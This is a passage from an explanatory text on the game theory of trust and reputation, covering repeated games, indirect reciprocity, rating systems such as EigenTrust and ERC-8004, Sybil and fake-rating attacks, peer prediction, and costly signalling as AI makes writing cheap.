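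Doubt about what the other player knows can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the second player knows that the first is selfish, but the first is not sure that the second knows. The first player still imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive, and the second pretends to be deceived because it gains from the cooperation.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model with human players and found that it predicted their behaviour well. But its predictions depend on which unusual type the players suspect they might be facing. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suitably chosen type, however small its probability, can produce essentially any outcome the folk theorem allows. Kreps and colleagues also find that if each player suspects only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, long-run cooperation is one of several equilibria.

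### Why a false reputation fades

A seller can imitate a reliable one indefinitely if buyers see everything it does and the dealings have no fixed end. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that when buyers see only noisy evidence of what the seller does, they almost surely learn its true type eventually if its reputation is for conduct that would not be an equilibrium of the one-off game.

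To see why, suppose buyers expected even a selfish seller to deliver every time. They would then learn nothing about its type from good or bad reports, so its reputation would not depend on its work, and it would have no reputational reason to deliver. A selfish seller must therefore skimp sometimes. But then the reports about it differ on average from those about a reliable seller, and buyers gradually learn which type it is.

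For example, suppose half of all skimped jobs and 2% of properly done ones lead to a bad report. Buyers are 99.9% sure that a seller is reliable, and know that a selfish one would skimp on a tenth of its jobs. One bad report lowers their confidence to about 99.7%, so skimping once does the seller almost no harm. But a selfish seller gets bad reports on 6.8% of its jobs instead of 2%. After about 190 jobs, the reports would typically lower the buyers' confidence to one half.

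A reputation can still be valuable while it lasts. In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine proved that even a small chance of being a committed type guarantees a sufficiently patient agent nearly the average payoff it could get by binding itself. Their result counts payoffs from the start of the game, whereas Cripps and colleagues study what happens eventually. Losing a false reputation also does not have to end cooperation. The agents end up in an equilibrium of the repeated game with known types, where the fear of losing future business may still keep the seller honest.

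*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to agents that do not know what others believe about them. Reputations can last if something keeps renewing the doubt about an agent's type, such as occasional changes in a firm's ownership. Better monitoring would also help. If every job came with a proof that exposed any skimping, a selfish seller could not hide small lapses among honest mistakes, because a single lapse would reveal that it was selfish.

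### When partners change

Suppose a seller serves ten buyers in turn, and each buyer knows only about its own deals. A seller that skimps loses only one customer, whose next deal is ten deals away. Full service pays if d¹⁰ is at least 0.6, so d must be at least 0.95. If the buyers tell one another about skimping and all stop paying, d again has to be only 0.6 or more.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes cooperate without such communication. In the model, as Pei (2023) describes it in *Lecture 16*, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma every round with a random partner whose identity and history they do not know. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and then defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads from player to player until someone defects against the player who started it.

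With the payoffs used here and a group of four, a defector gains 1 at first and causes its partner to start defecting too. In the next round it has a two-thirds chance of meeting a player that still cooperates, and after that everyone defects. Cooperation is worthwhile if d is at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. Players in larger groups must be more patient because defection takes longer to spread back to the player who started it.

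The players must also be willing to spread defection. Someone who has just met the first defector knows that nearly everyone else still cooperates, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. Kandori's result therefore requires that a player lose a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and in large groups the required loss is implausibly large.

Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to cooperating. Ellison sets the chance of this so that a player is indifferent between cooperating and being the first to defect. Once others are defecting, causing one more player to defect does less additional harm, so a player that has met a defector prefers to defect. He also showed that sufficiently patient players don't need the random number if they treat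 the rounds as several separate games played in rotation.

Forgiveness also limits the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's rule, a single accidental defection eventually destroys cooperation for everyone. *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (Xu, Song and van der Schaar, 2013) points out that forgiveness is hard to organise in a network where agents see only their neighbours, because they can't tell whether the others are still punishing or have forgiven. It proposes ratings instead, which a tamper-proof module attached to each agent updates and shares with that agent's neighbours.

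Contagion works badly in the running example. A buyer that has just lost 6 to a skimper will probably meet an honest seller next. If it refused to pay, it would give up a gain of 4, so it pays, and the skimper goes unpunished. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, prove that large communities of very patient agents can overcome this problem. In the construction that Pei outlines, sellers deliver for a long first phase, skimp for a shorter second phase while buyers pay anyway, and then deliver forever. A buyer cheated in the first phase waits until the second to stop paying. By then it assumes that many others have been cheated too, and refusing saves it 6 because every seller is skimping. Anonymous trade is therefore possible in principle, but a real market seems unlikely to coordinate on such a plan.

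A community can also leave punishment to specialists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2015) find in *Sustaining Cooperation* that if specialised enforcers are effective enough, it is best for them alone to punish each defection, and only once. Ordinary agents can then keep cooperating with one another.

### Judging an agent by whom it refused

Communities can sustain more cooperation when agents know something about their partners. Kandori proved a folk theorem for agents that carry visible labels, such as a good or bad reputation. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when an agent that helps one partner receives help from others.

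*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models indirect reciprocity with random pairs in which a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's image score and refusing lowers it. Discriminating donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. In a simplified version with two scores, such donors can resist defectors only if the probability of knowing a recipient's score exceeds c/b. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 2, so agents must know their partners' scores more than half the time.

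Population size matters for the same reason. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, when about ten onlookers saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100.

Under image scoring, a donor that refuses to help a defector lowers its own score, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund recognised. Suppose donors help only agents whose last action was to help. If agents are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, an agent will be a recipient once, on average, before it next acts as a donor and gets a new score. A good score is therefore worth one extra benefit, or 2. Refusing a defector saves the donor 1 but loses it 2, so a selfish donor would help the defector, and defectors would go unpunished.

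The solution is to consider whom the donor refused to help. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched the possible rules for judging and acting on good and bad reputations and found eight that sustain cooperation, now called the leading eight. The table compares image scoring with two of them.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
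| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under either of the last two rules, a donor can refuse to help a defector without harming its own reputation. Some of the other six also depend on the donor's previous reputation. All eight let a bad donor restore its reputation by helping a good recipient.

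*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight are stable if agents almost always know one another's reputations and their patience exceeds c/b. With the payoffs used here, that threshold is 0.5, the same as for a fixed pair. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) works out how many errors such rules can withstand if everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. If a fraction μ of judgements are wrong, helping a good recipient instead of refusing raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. For the two rules in the table, a good reputation is again worth b, so helping is worthwhile if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this holds if fewer than a quarter of judgements are wrong.

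### When agents see different evidence

Agents that judge each other's reputations for themselves may disagree. Suppose A mistakenly believes that B is a defector and refuses to help B. C, who knows that B is honest, sees A refuse a good recipient and concludes that A is bad. If C then refuses to help A, those who still think well of A will think badly of C. Economists call this private monitoring. Each agent means to punish only defectors, but others can see its punishments as new defections.

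Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated groups of 50 agents, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Each bystander saw 90% of decisions and misperceived 5% of those it saw. Agents tended to copy more successful ones and could use one of the leading eight rules, always help or always refuse. The researchers tested each of the eight rules separately:

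- Four of them, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, almost died out, each accounting for 0.5% of the population or less on average.
- One rule accounted for half of the population, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody.
- Two rules accounted for 30% and 24%, with defectors making up most of the rest.
- Consistent Standing accounted for 89%. Like Stern Judging, it condemns good donors that help bad recipients, but it lets two bad agents recover by helping each other.

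Even with Consistent Standing, agents rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time. Under Stern Judging, reputations eventually became random, although at these payoffs the rule would remain stable with up to 40% errors if everyone shared the same mistaken opinions. Agents can still coordinate when they all share a mistake, but even rare private mistakes can lead to conflict between them.

Simple Standing failed for another reason. It gives a good reputation to anyone who refuses to help someone with a bad one, so defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing other defectors. When defectors made up a third of the population, the rule's followers regarded 31% of the defectors as good. But *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a mathematical result that Simple Standing can be stable under private judgement, while Stern Judging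 cannot. The findings are compatible because a rule may survive once nearly everyone follows it yet be unable to displace an established population of defectors.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that cooperation can become stable if agents rate one another on a graded scale instead of as simply good or bad. A trusted agent can then make one mistake without losing its good reputation.

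Agents can reduce the disagreement itself by communicating. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that rules which fail under private judgement may sustain full cooperation if agents share and discuss what they have seen, and they cite experiments in which gossip aligned people's opinions. A central record also reduces disagreement, because everyone who consults it sees the same reputation, even if it is wrong. In the example with ten buyers, such a record would lower the required d from 0.95 to 0.6, provided the buyers report honestly and the seller cannot return under a new name.

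## Rating systems when identities are cheap

A shared record of past conduct deters skimping only if a bad record stays with the agent that earned it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented illnesses in an online support group and joined another group each time members found her out. Software agents can change names even more easily. A rating system for them also has to combine many agents' reports into one score and give those agents a reason to report honestly.

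### New names and entry fees

Suppose sellers in the running example can take a new name for free and buyers trust newcomers. A seller can then skimp on every deal and change names after each one, earning 5 per deal instead of 2. Buyers who foresee this refuse all newcomers, including honest ones.

Charging an entry fee E for each name can restore trust. Skimping saves the seller 3, but if the seller has another deal, which happens with probability d, it must buy a new name. Skimping therefore costs it dE on average, and it delivers in full if E is at least 3/d, which is 3.33 for d = 0.9. An honest seller pays the fee once and expects to earn 20 from its deals, so joining is still worthwhile. If only half of all skimping appeared on the record, the fee would have to be 6.67.

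The fee harms honest sellers that expect little business. An honest seller that expects to make only one deal would earn 2, less than the fee of 3.33, so it stays out. A skimper that plans to make one deal and leave would earn 5, or 1.67 after the fee, so it joins. Keeping such skimpers out would take a fee of at least 5, and an honest seller would then need an average of two and a half deals to break even.

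Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee also affects rich and poor differently. In their example, money matters a hundred times as much to some players as to others, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating and rejoining would keep the poor out. Sharing the fees among current members would return the money to those who stay for an average time, but it would also encourage members to stay just to collect a share.

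Without a fee, treating newcomers badly can still discourage players from starting over under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick study a large population whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Veterans cooperate with one another, and newcomers cooperate with everyone, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each round and new ones replace them, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to make starting over unattractive. With the payoffs used earlier, players then average about 1.95 per round instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

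In the running example, a new seller could pay its dues by charging 2.67 for its first deal instead of 6. This costs the seller as much as the 3.33 fee, but the money goes to the first buyer. The buyer is also more willing to take a risk at the lower price, because the buyer needs only a 27% chance of full service instead of 60%.

Friedman and Resnick's other solution is to give each person a single name per market without revealing who holds it. They explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope lined with carbon paper:

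1. A member writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
2. An intermediary checks that this person has not asked before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
3. The member opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to other members.

The intermediary knows who has a name but not which name they have. Other members can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a signed name, so nobody gains by starting again under a new one. For software agents, the intermediary would have to identify the person or firm behind each program, because one owner can run thousands.

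### Combining ratings with EigenTrust

Simply averaging all ratings gives a liar's opinion as much weight as an honest agent's. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed weighting each rating by the rater's reputation. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where some members supplied fake files.

Let s_ij be the number of good deals that agent i has had with agent j, minus the number of bad ones. The algorithm turns these numbers into shares, so that no agent can hand out unlimited praise:

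c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

It then updates every agent's trust score t_i repeatedly until the scores settle:

new t_i = (1 − a)(c_1i t_1 + c_2i t_2 + … + c_ni t_n) + a p_i

The last term gives a fixed share a of all trust to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. If there is only one, p_i is 1 for that member and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose A is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. A's good deals outnumber its bad ones by three with B and by one with C, so A gives three-quarters of its trust to B and a quarter to C. B and C have dealt only with A, and give it all of theirs. If A starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0, the first update gives A 0.2, B 0.6 and C 0.2. The scores eventually settle at 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which further updates leave unchanged:

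- A: 0.8 × (3/9 + 1/9) + 0.2 = 5/9
- B: 0.8 × 3/4 × 5/9 = 3/9
- C: 0.8 × 1/4 × 5/9 = 1/9

Now suppose D and E join and praise only each other. If nobody else trusts them, their praise for each other leaves their scores at zero. But suppose D treats C well once, and C then divides its trust equally between A and D. Without pre-trusted members, trust would flow from C to D and then stay with D and E, who would end up with all of it. With a = 0.2, the scores of A, B and C settle at 5/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and D and E share the remaining 2/11.

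In general, a closed group ends up with 1/a times the trust it receives from outside, which is five times here. The pre-trusted members limit this multiplication but do not prevent it. D even scores slightly higher than C, the only outsider that trusted it. If D or E were pre-trusted, the protection would fail, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted members.

In simulations of EigenTrust, when 40% of members were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake if members chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, this fell to about 10%, and much of that came from honest members' own mistakes. In the most effective attack, some malicious members behaved well and passed the trust they earned to others that supplied only fake files. Attackers needed about 400 genuine files to spread 5,000 fake ones this way, compared with more than 1,000 when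 each malicious member supplied both kinds of file.

EigenTrust also has to let newcomers build a reputation, so members choose a source with a score of zero 10% of the time. An attacker can crowd out honest newcomers by creating thousands of fake identities with scores of zero, which is called a Sybil attack. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new member solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading text in an image. This helps little when the honest members are also AI agents.

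### Paying for honest reports

Even a real customer may have no reason to tell the truth. Jurca and Faltings (2003) note in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* that any report helps the rater's competitors. Praise can also increase demand for a supplier the rater wants to keep using, and a false complaint can reduce that demand. Friedman and Resnick add that eBay users seemed reluctant to criticise a trading partner who could criticise them in return.

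Even when nobody can check what a rater experienced, a system can compare the rater's report with another rater's, which is called peer prediction. In Jurca and Faltings's 2003 scheme, a rater gets paid only if the next report about the same agent matches its own. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium as long as fewer than half of all reports are false and agents usually behave the same way twice in a row.

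The second condition fails when bad experiences are rare. A customer who has had one may still expect the next customer to be satisfied, and would then earn more by reporting satisfaction. A system can correct this by paying more for matching reports of bad experiences.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. A satisfied customer thinks the next customer will be satisfied with probability 0.87, and a dissatisfied customer thinks the probability is 0.39. The system pays a customer $1.54 for a positive report that matches another customer's report and $2.62 for a negative report that matches.

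| Customer's experience | Expected payment for a positive report | Expected payment for a negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad | 0.39 × 1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × 2.62 = $1.60 |

Either way, a customer earns $1 more by telling the truth if the other customer is honest. But the customers could agree to call every plumber bad. Their reports would always match, and each would earn $2.62 instead of the $1.40 they would average by being honest.

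Jurca and Faltings solve this by comparing each report with at least four others and paying the most when all but one match it. Honest reports often show this pattern because even good plumbers sometimes disappoint a customer. If everyone tells the same lie, all the reports match, so the pattern never appears. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that a modified scheme can make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium.

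People may not choose the equilibrium the designer intended. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) found that participants who received peer-prediction payments learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most participants were honest without them. Other experiments have found honest reporting under peer prediction, so the evidence is mixed.

A seller can also pay a buyer more than the buyer loses by lying. A false report about the plumber costs the customer only $1 on average. In the running example, a seller with d = 0.9 expects to earn 18 from future deals, so it could easily afford to pay a cheated buyer for a good rating. A seller that controls the other raters can write the matching reports itself without paying anyone.

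### What happened when anyone could rate

ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives AI agents a public place to collect ratings. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Its reputation registry stores ratings, which anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can submit. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as cryptographic proofs or attestation reports.

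For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the linked files and examined payments made through x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services. They found no working version of the third registry on these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
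| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

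Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and few ratings included evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment but does not require it. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments and found that, on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent any agent the type of payment that x402 uses.

To find linked reviewers, the researchers identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer's account, and grouped reviewers with the same first funder. A shared funder doesn't prove a common owner, because a company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain without a common owner. The researchers traced 80 accounts on Base to one operator. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again.

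The scores would be unreliable even if every reviewer were honest. The same field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of these values, which have almost no limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not help much. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent could pass 90 with one more top rating. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with payments they could trace had earned $0.70.

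The standard warns against averaging unfiltered ratings and leaves outside services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems this requires did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on the influence of reviewers who share a funder, and proof with every rating that a deal took place.

Proof of a deal would make fake ratings more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because a seller can buy from itself. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system run by Kroehl's company that scores agents from records signed by both sides of a deal. Requiring two signatures stops a stranger from inventing a deal, but a seller with two accounts can supply both. In the running example, a seller who makes a fake purchase at a price of 6 pays itself and loses only the market's fees. At a 5% fee, ten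 fake purchases would cost 3, less than the 5 a skimper earns from one buyer who believes the ratings.

### Ratings that fade

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, limit the effect of each rating in Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use. Cairn keeps two totals for everything it rates, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, both starting at 1. A rating of s between 0 and 1 adds s to α and 1 − s to β. If n is the amount added so far, the score is

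c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 1/2, where c = n/(n + 3).

With few ratings, c is small and the score stays near one half. A single rating of 0 lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.46, and ten ratings of 1 raise it to 0.82. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so without new ones the 0.82 would fall to 0.72 in that time. This lets scores follow changes in quality, but it also lets a skimper bring its score back toward one half by waiting.

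In simulations, this system identified nearly all agents that always gave wrong answers, as long as others kept using them occasionally. When agents refused to use anyone with a low score, detection almost collapsed, because the old evidence faded and nobody gathered new evidence. The buyers in the running example punish a skimper by refusing to deal with it, so under such a system their evidence against it would gradually fade. False accusations did little damage while honest raters were in the majority, but once there were about as many dishonest raters as honest ones, the system misclassified nearly all the honest agents as bad. Limiting the effect of each rating therefore does not protect against someone who can create a majority of the raters.

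Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings largely agreed with those of a second model but had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site, which suggests that popularity is a poor guide to comment quality. This comparison did not test whether Cairn can predict which agents will keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them.

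### Ratings without exposing the deals

Public ratings can reveal who trades with whom, which many businesses want to keep secret. *Design of Trusted Market Platforms using Permissioned Blockchains and Game Theory* (Narang, 2018) proposes a market in which buyers use a cryptographic protocol to combine their ratings of each seller without revealing them individually. The secret sharing described earlier can do this. If three buyers rate a seller 1, 1 and 0, they can add their shares and publish only the total, 2. But with so few buyers, the one that gave the 0 can work out that both others gave a 1, so the method needs many raters to keep individual ratings private.

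A seller could also keep its own record if every buyer signed a receipt saying whether the service was good. The seller could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds 95 good receipts from different deals, without revealing the buyers or the prices. But it could be hiding 100 bad receipts, so the proof also has to establish how many deals there were. Someone must keep that count, such as the service that handles the payments.

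Blind signatures could show that a rating comes from a real deal without revealing which one. When a buyer pays, the market operator would blindly sign a token that is valid for one rating of that seller. The buyer could submit the rating later, and anyone could check the operator's signature, but nobody, including the operator, could tell which buyer wrote it. This would protect honest critics from retaliation.

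The same secrecy would protect a dishonest seller, who could buy from itself through 80 accounts and receive 80 valid tokens. Xiong and colleagues were able to trace such accounts to a single operator only because the payments were public.

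## Costly signals and cheap talk

A seller with no record, no deposit and no proof of its work can still convince a buyer by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a seller that skimps. Economists call this a costly signal. Biologists use the same idea to explain why gazelles leap into the air when wild dogs are near. Leaping wastes energy that a slow gazelle cannot spare, and dogs are more likely to chase the gazelles that leap less.

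### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer pays each worker what it expects them to produce. Education does not raise productivity in the model, but a level of education y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2.

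Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers go without education if 2 − y* < 1, and productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would keep 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while a productive worker would keep 1.25 with it and 1 without it. Only productive workers then get the education, which confirms the employer's belief. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

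A signal separates the types if it costs the wrong type more than that type would gain from being trusted, and costs the right type less than that type would gain. A lower cost for the right type isn't enough. Spence points out that if education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish productive workers from the rest, and three units would cost productive workers 1.5 for a gain of 1.

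### What a reliable seller must spend

Separation is harder in the running example because a seller that always skimps gains more from the buyer's trust than a reliable seller does. A single sale is worth 2 to the reliable seller and 5 to the skimping seller, so a signal must cost the reliable seller at most 2 and the skimping seller at least 5.

Suppose an examiner sets test jobs and sends back any work that falls short. A reliable seller, already practised, can pass at a cost of 1.5, but a skimper would have to learn the work first, at a cost of 6. After the exam and the sale, the reliable seller gains 0.5 and the skimper would lose 1, so only the reliable seller takes the exam. A buyer that would refuse every seller without the exam, because only half are reliable, can now pay any seller that has passed.

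A signal can also work when it costs both types the same, if one type gains more from being trusted. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) treats this as the second basic kind of signalling. Suppose a skimper makes one sale before buyers find out, while an honest seller keeps its customers. Each seller can first spend 5 on something conspicuous, such as an advertising campaign that contains no information.

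| Seller | Gain from trust | Gain after spending 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one sale | 2 | −3 |
| Honest, two sales | 4 | −1 |
| Honest, three sales | 6 | 1 |
| Skimper, one sale | 5 | 0 |

An honest seller that expects three or more sales is willing to spend the 5, and a skimper gains nothing by copying it. If the campaign costs slightly more than 5, the skimper loses money. Future business deterred skimping in repeated dealings, but this skimper always skimps, so here future business only makes trust more valuable to the honest seller. Whether the signal works depends on how quickly buyers discover skimping. If a skimper could make two sales before buyers found out, the campaign would have to cost 10, and an honest seller would need more than five sales to profit.

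### Waste, and signals that everyone sends

Signals can leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's workers are productive and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone 1.5. In a separating equilibrium, the less productive workers get 1, and the productive ones keep 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5 because y* is above 1. Productive workers benefit only if they are a minority. If they make up a fifth of the workforce and y* is 1.1, a productive worker keeps 1.45 by signalling, compared with the 1.2 everyone gets if nobody signals.

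Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 and does not sort the workers any better. Spence shows that two groups with identical abilities, such as men and women, could face these two standards indefinitely, because the employer's experience would confirm its beliefs about both groups.

The exam in the running example can be wasteful too. When seven in ten sellers are reliable, the buyer pays without any signal, and the average joint gain is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9. If the buyer insists on the exam, the average joint gain falls to 0.7 × (6 − 1.5) = 3.15. The buyer's average gain rises from 1 to 2.8, but each reliable seller's gain falls from 2 to 0.5. When only half of sellers are reliable, the exam is worthwhile because there would be no trade without it, and the average joint gain with it is 2.25.

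As with entry fees, a seller can avoid some of this waste by giving the money to the buyer. Charging 1 instead of 6 for its first job would separate the types just as effectively as spending 5 on advertising.

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal. Suppose seven in ten sellers are reliable, and buyers refuse any seller without a certificate that costs every seller 1. All sellers, reliable or not, buy the certificate because they would lose the sale without it. Buyers learn nothing and pay the same price they would have paid without the certificate, so each seller is 1 worse off. Spence concludes that job requirements can persist even though they convey no information.

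In another pooling equilibrium, nobody signals. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, for whether such an equilibrium is plausible. Suppose half of Spence's workers are productive and everyone gets 1.5 without education. A less productive worker who acquired 0.6 units of education would keep at most 1.4, and so would never do it, whereas a productive worker could keep 1.7. The employer should therefore conclude that a worker with 0.6 units is productive, and the pooling equilibrium fails the test. The same reasoning eliminates every separating equilibrium except the one with the least education, at y* = 1. Sensible beliefs can thus lead to wasteful signalling, since productive workers keep the 1.5 they had before and the others drop to 1. In the running example, a buyer that already pays everyone 6 avoids this problem, because reliable sellers have nothing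 to gain by distinguishing themselves.

### How much words can convey

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check, unlike verifiable disclosure. It can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that the better-informed side then reports only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a seller knows how much service a buyer needs, and the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to buy exactly what it needs, but the seller wants it to buy 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount that side wants. If the buyer believed precise reports, the seller would add 0.1 to each. If the buyer then subtracted 0.1, the seller would add more.

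A vaguer report avoids this problem. The seller reports only whether the need is below or above 0.3, and the buyer purchases the average for that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, the seller wants the buyer to purchase 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so the seller is indifferent. The seller prefers 0.15 when the need is lower and 0.65 when the need is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

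If the seller wants the buyer to purchase b more than it needs, an equilibrium with N different messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The last column below shows how much the best such equilibrium reduces the buyer's average squared error compared with always purchasing 0.5.

| Extra amount the seller wants (b) | Most messages possible | Reduction in the buyer's error |
|---|---|---|
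| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

With only one message, the seller conveys nothing. This is also an equilibrium when b is small, because a buyer that expects meaningless messages ignores them, and the seller then has no reason to choose them carefully. Both sides do better on average with more messages, but only if they expect the messages to mean something.

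In the running example, the buyer should refuse to pay a skimper, but a skimper still wants to be paid, so it would also claim to be reliable. The buyer therefore learns nothing from a seller's claim of reliability.

### When thinking becomes cheap

Much of what people write to strangers also works as a costly signal, because writing takes thought. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call an action that demonstrates something about a person's mind a "mental proof". A careful apology, for example, shows that the writer values the relationship enough to spend time on the apology. It also shows that the writer understands what went wrong, much as a correct answer in a technical interview shows that a candidate knows the subject. This evidence of understanding resembles the cryptographic proofs of knowledge described earlier, because someone without the knowledge would find it very hard to produce.

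A language model can write an apology or an answer from a short prompt, so the recipient can no longer be certain that the sender made the effort or has the knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments in which people found apologies written largely by AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects.

The damage depends on how AI changes each type's costs. If both types can send the signal at the same low cost, it no longer separates them. If AI halves both costs, the signal can still work, but only when less is at stake. In the running example, the exam would then cost a reliable seller 0.75 and a skimper 3. The exam would no longer deter a skimper, who gains 5 by being trusted, but it would still work in a market where trust was worth less than 3 to a skimper.

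Job applications provide the best field evidence. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the freelance platform Freelancer.com from 2021 to 2024, using a language model to score how closely applications matched the job description. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable.

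Before ChatGPT, applications that took workers longer to write were better tailored and more likely to lead to a job completed with five stars. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application. Making one a standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. In the 2024 data, this value had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent still did, but employers cannot see it. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were on average less well tailored.

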